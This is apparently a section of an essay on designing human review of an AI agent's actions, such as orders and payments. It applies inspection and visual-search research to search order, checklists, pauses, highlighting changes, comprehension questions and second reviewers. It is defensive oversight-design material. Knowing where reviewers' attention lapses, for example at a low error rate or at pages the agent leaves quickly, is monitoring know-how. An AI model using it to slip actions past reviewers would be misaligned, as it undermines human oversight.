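The search model suggests that reviewers should go through a page in a fixed order, but the evidence is mixed. Drew and Williams cite research in which one of the clearest differences between good and poor baggage screeners was how much their response times varied, which may reflect how systematically they searched. See and colleagues mention a virtual aircraft inspection in which beginners found more defects after watching experts' scanning patterns.

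*Sample records for visual inspection process*, a collection of research abstracts, describes a factory that introduced a set inspection sequence and had fewer defects reach its customers. The factory also reduced its use of magnifying glasses and replaced inspection templates that caused glare, so the sequence may account for only part of the improvement.

Forcing people to search in a set order can make them worse at searching. When the veil over the Waldo drawings lifted from a new area every 0.54 seconds, in reading order, students found fewer targets and raised more false alarms (27 per cent, compared with 22 per cent). The pace may have made them move on before they had finished an area. Teaching novices to cover the whole chest X-ray also backfired.

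Reviewers should therefore set their own pace and be free to go back. They should also move through the few important fields, which the interface could mark on every order, instead of following a grid. Searching all of the five pages an agent typically visits would take nearly two minutes even at the model's optimistic pace, while checking five fields might take ten seconds.

#### Checklists

A checklist records what the reviewer has checked, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. In the trace-review studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people did better with a checklist than with a flowchart but took longer, and a checklist built into the trace didn't help them find more errors.

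That checklist came from the agent's own account of its work. It would be safer to write one from the user's request, before the agent starts. Each item should also state what counts as correct, because inspectors need clear criteria for accepting or rejecting something. "Date: 21 March" is better than "Check the date", which a reviewer can tick after reading any date.

Ticking can become as automatic as approving. Planted problems would reveal whether reviewers still read the fields they tick.

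#### Pauses

A pause can make the agent wait for the reviewer, or make the reviewer wait before answering. The evidence against making reviewers wait is fairly strong. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues on rare targets, people received a "speeding ticket" when they answered too quickly. They slowed down but became no more accurate. Peltier and Becker suggest that people had already decided there was no target and were just waiting to say so.

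Making the agent wait is more useful. In the search model, a reviewer has at best a 24 per cent chance of finding a problem on a page that the agent leaves after five seconds. If the agent stops before payment and keeps the page open, the reviewer can look for as long as necessary. The pause adds no delay when the reviewer needs no extra time, but a booking may expire while the reviewer is away.

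See and colleagues report that inspectors miss defects when they have too little time and raise more false alarms when they have too much.

#### Showing only what changed

In the search model, halving the area to search halves the time. If a click changes 5 per cent of a screen, a reviewer who sees only the changed part can search it in about a second instead of 21. Even a random search of that part would have a 95 per cent chance of success after about three seconds.

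The best evidence comes from the radiologists who alternated between old and new mammograms. Wu and Wolfe say the radiologists' accuracy improved by about 6 per cent, and they attribute the time saved to fewer eye movements between the two images. Alternating works best when the images are nearly identical, so when an agent moves to a new page, the software would have to compare fields instead of pixels.

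The reviewer would still need a list of preselected options, because a box that was ticked in advance hasn't changed.

#### Questions about a field

Reviewers can approve an order without reading it, but to correctly answer "Which date is on this order?" they have to keep looking until they find the date, unless they guess or remember it. The best evidence for this is Lain and colleagues' phishing experiment, in which far fewer attacks succeeded when people had to identify a link's domain.

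Copying the date isn't the same as checking it, so the software should also compare the answer with the user's request.

Three questions, at 7 to 10 seconds each, would take as long as a complete search of the screen, so asking one question about the field with the most at stake is probably better. Varying the field from order to order would keep reviewers from learning to look only at the date, but they would have to find a different field each time.

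#### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch problems that the first didn't see or misjudged. The inspectors in See's experiment caught 85 per cent of defective parts and rejected 35 per cent of good ones. If two inspectors that accurate made unrelated mistakes, and either could reject a part, together they would catch 98 per cent of defective parts but also reject 58 per cent of good ones. If both had to agree to reject a part, they would reject just 12 per cent of good parts but catch 72 per cent of defective ones, fewer than one inspector alone.

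Real reviewers would gain less because their mistakes are related. Small print that one person skips is easy for the next to skip, and searching in pairs was one of the remedies that failed for rare targets.

How the second reviewer gets the work also matters. According to *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks*, when inspection is repeated, people detect fewer of the remaining defects at each stage because each stage leaves fewer to find. Suppose 100 of 1,000 orders are wrong and the first reviewer stops 80 of them. If the second reviewer sees only the 920 approved orders, about 2 per cent are wrong instead of 10 per cent, and the low-prevalence effect gets stronger. A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved every order has even less reason to search.

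The second reviewer should therefore see a mix of approved and rejected orders, without the first reviewer's answers. This takes more work than checking only the approved orders, but the second reviewer encounters problems more often and judges each order independently.

Few companies can afford to review every order twice, so they have to choose which ones get a second review. The size of the payment, or whether the action can be undone, is a more sensible basis for that choice than the first reviewer's confidence. See tested repeat inspections based on inspectors' confidence and found them neither effective nor efficient. Confidence didn't predict missed defects in the coding experiment either.
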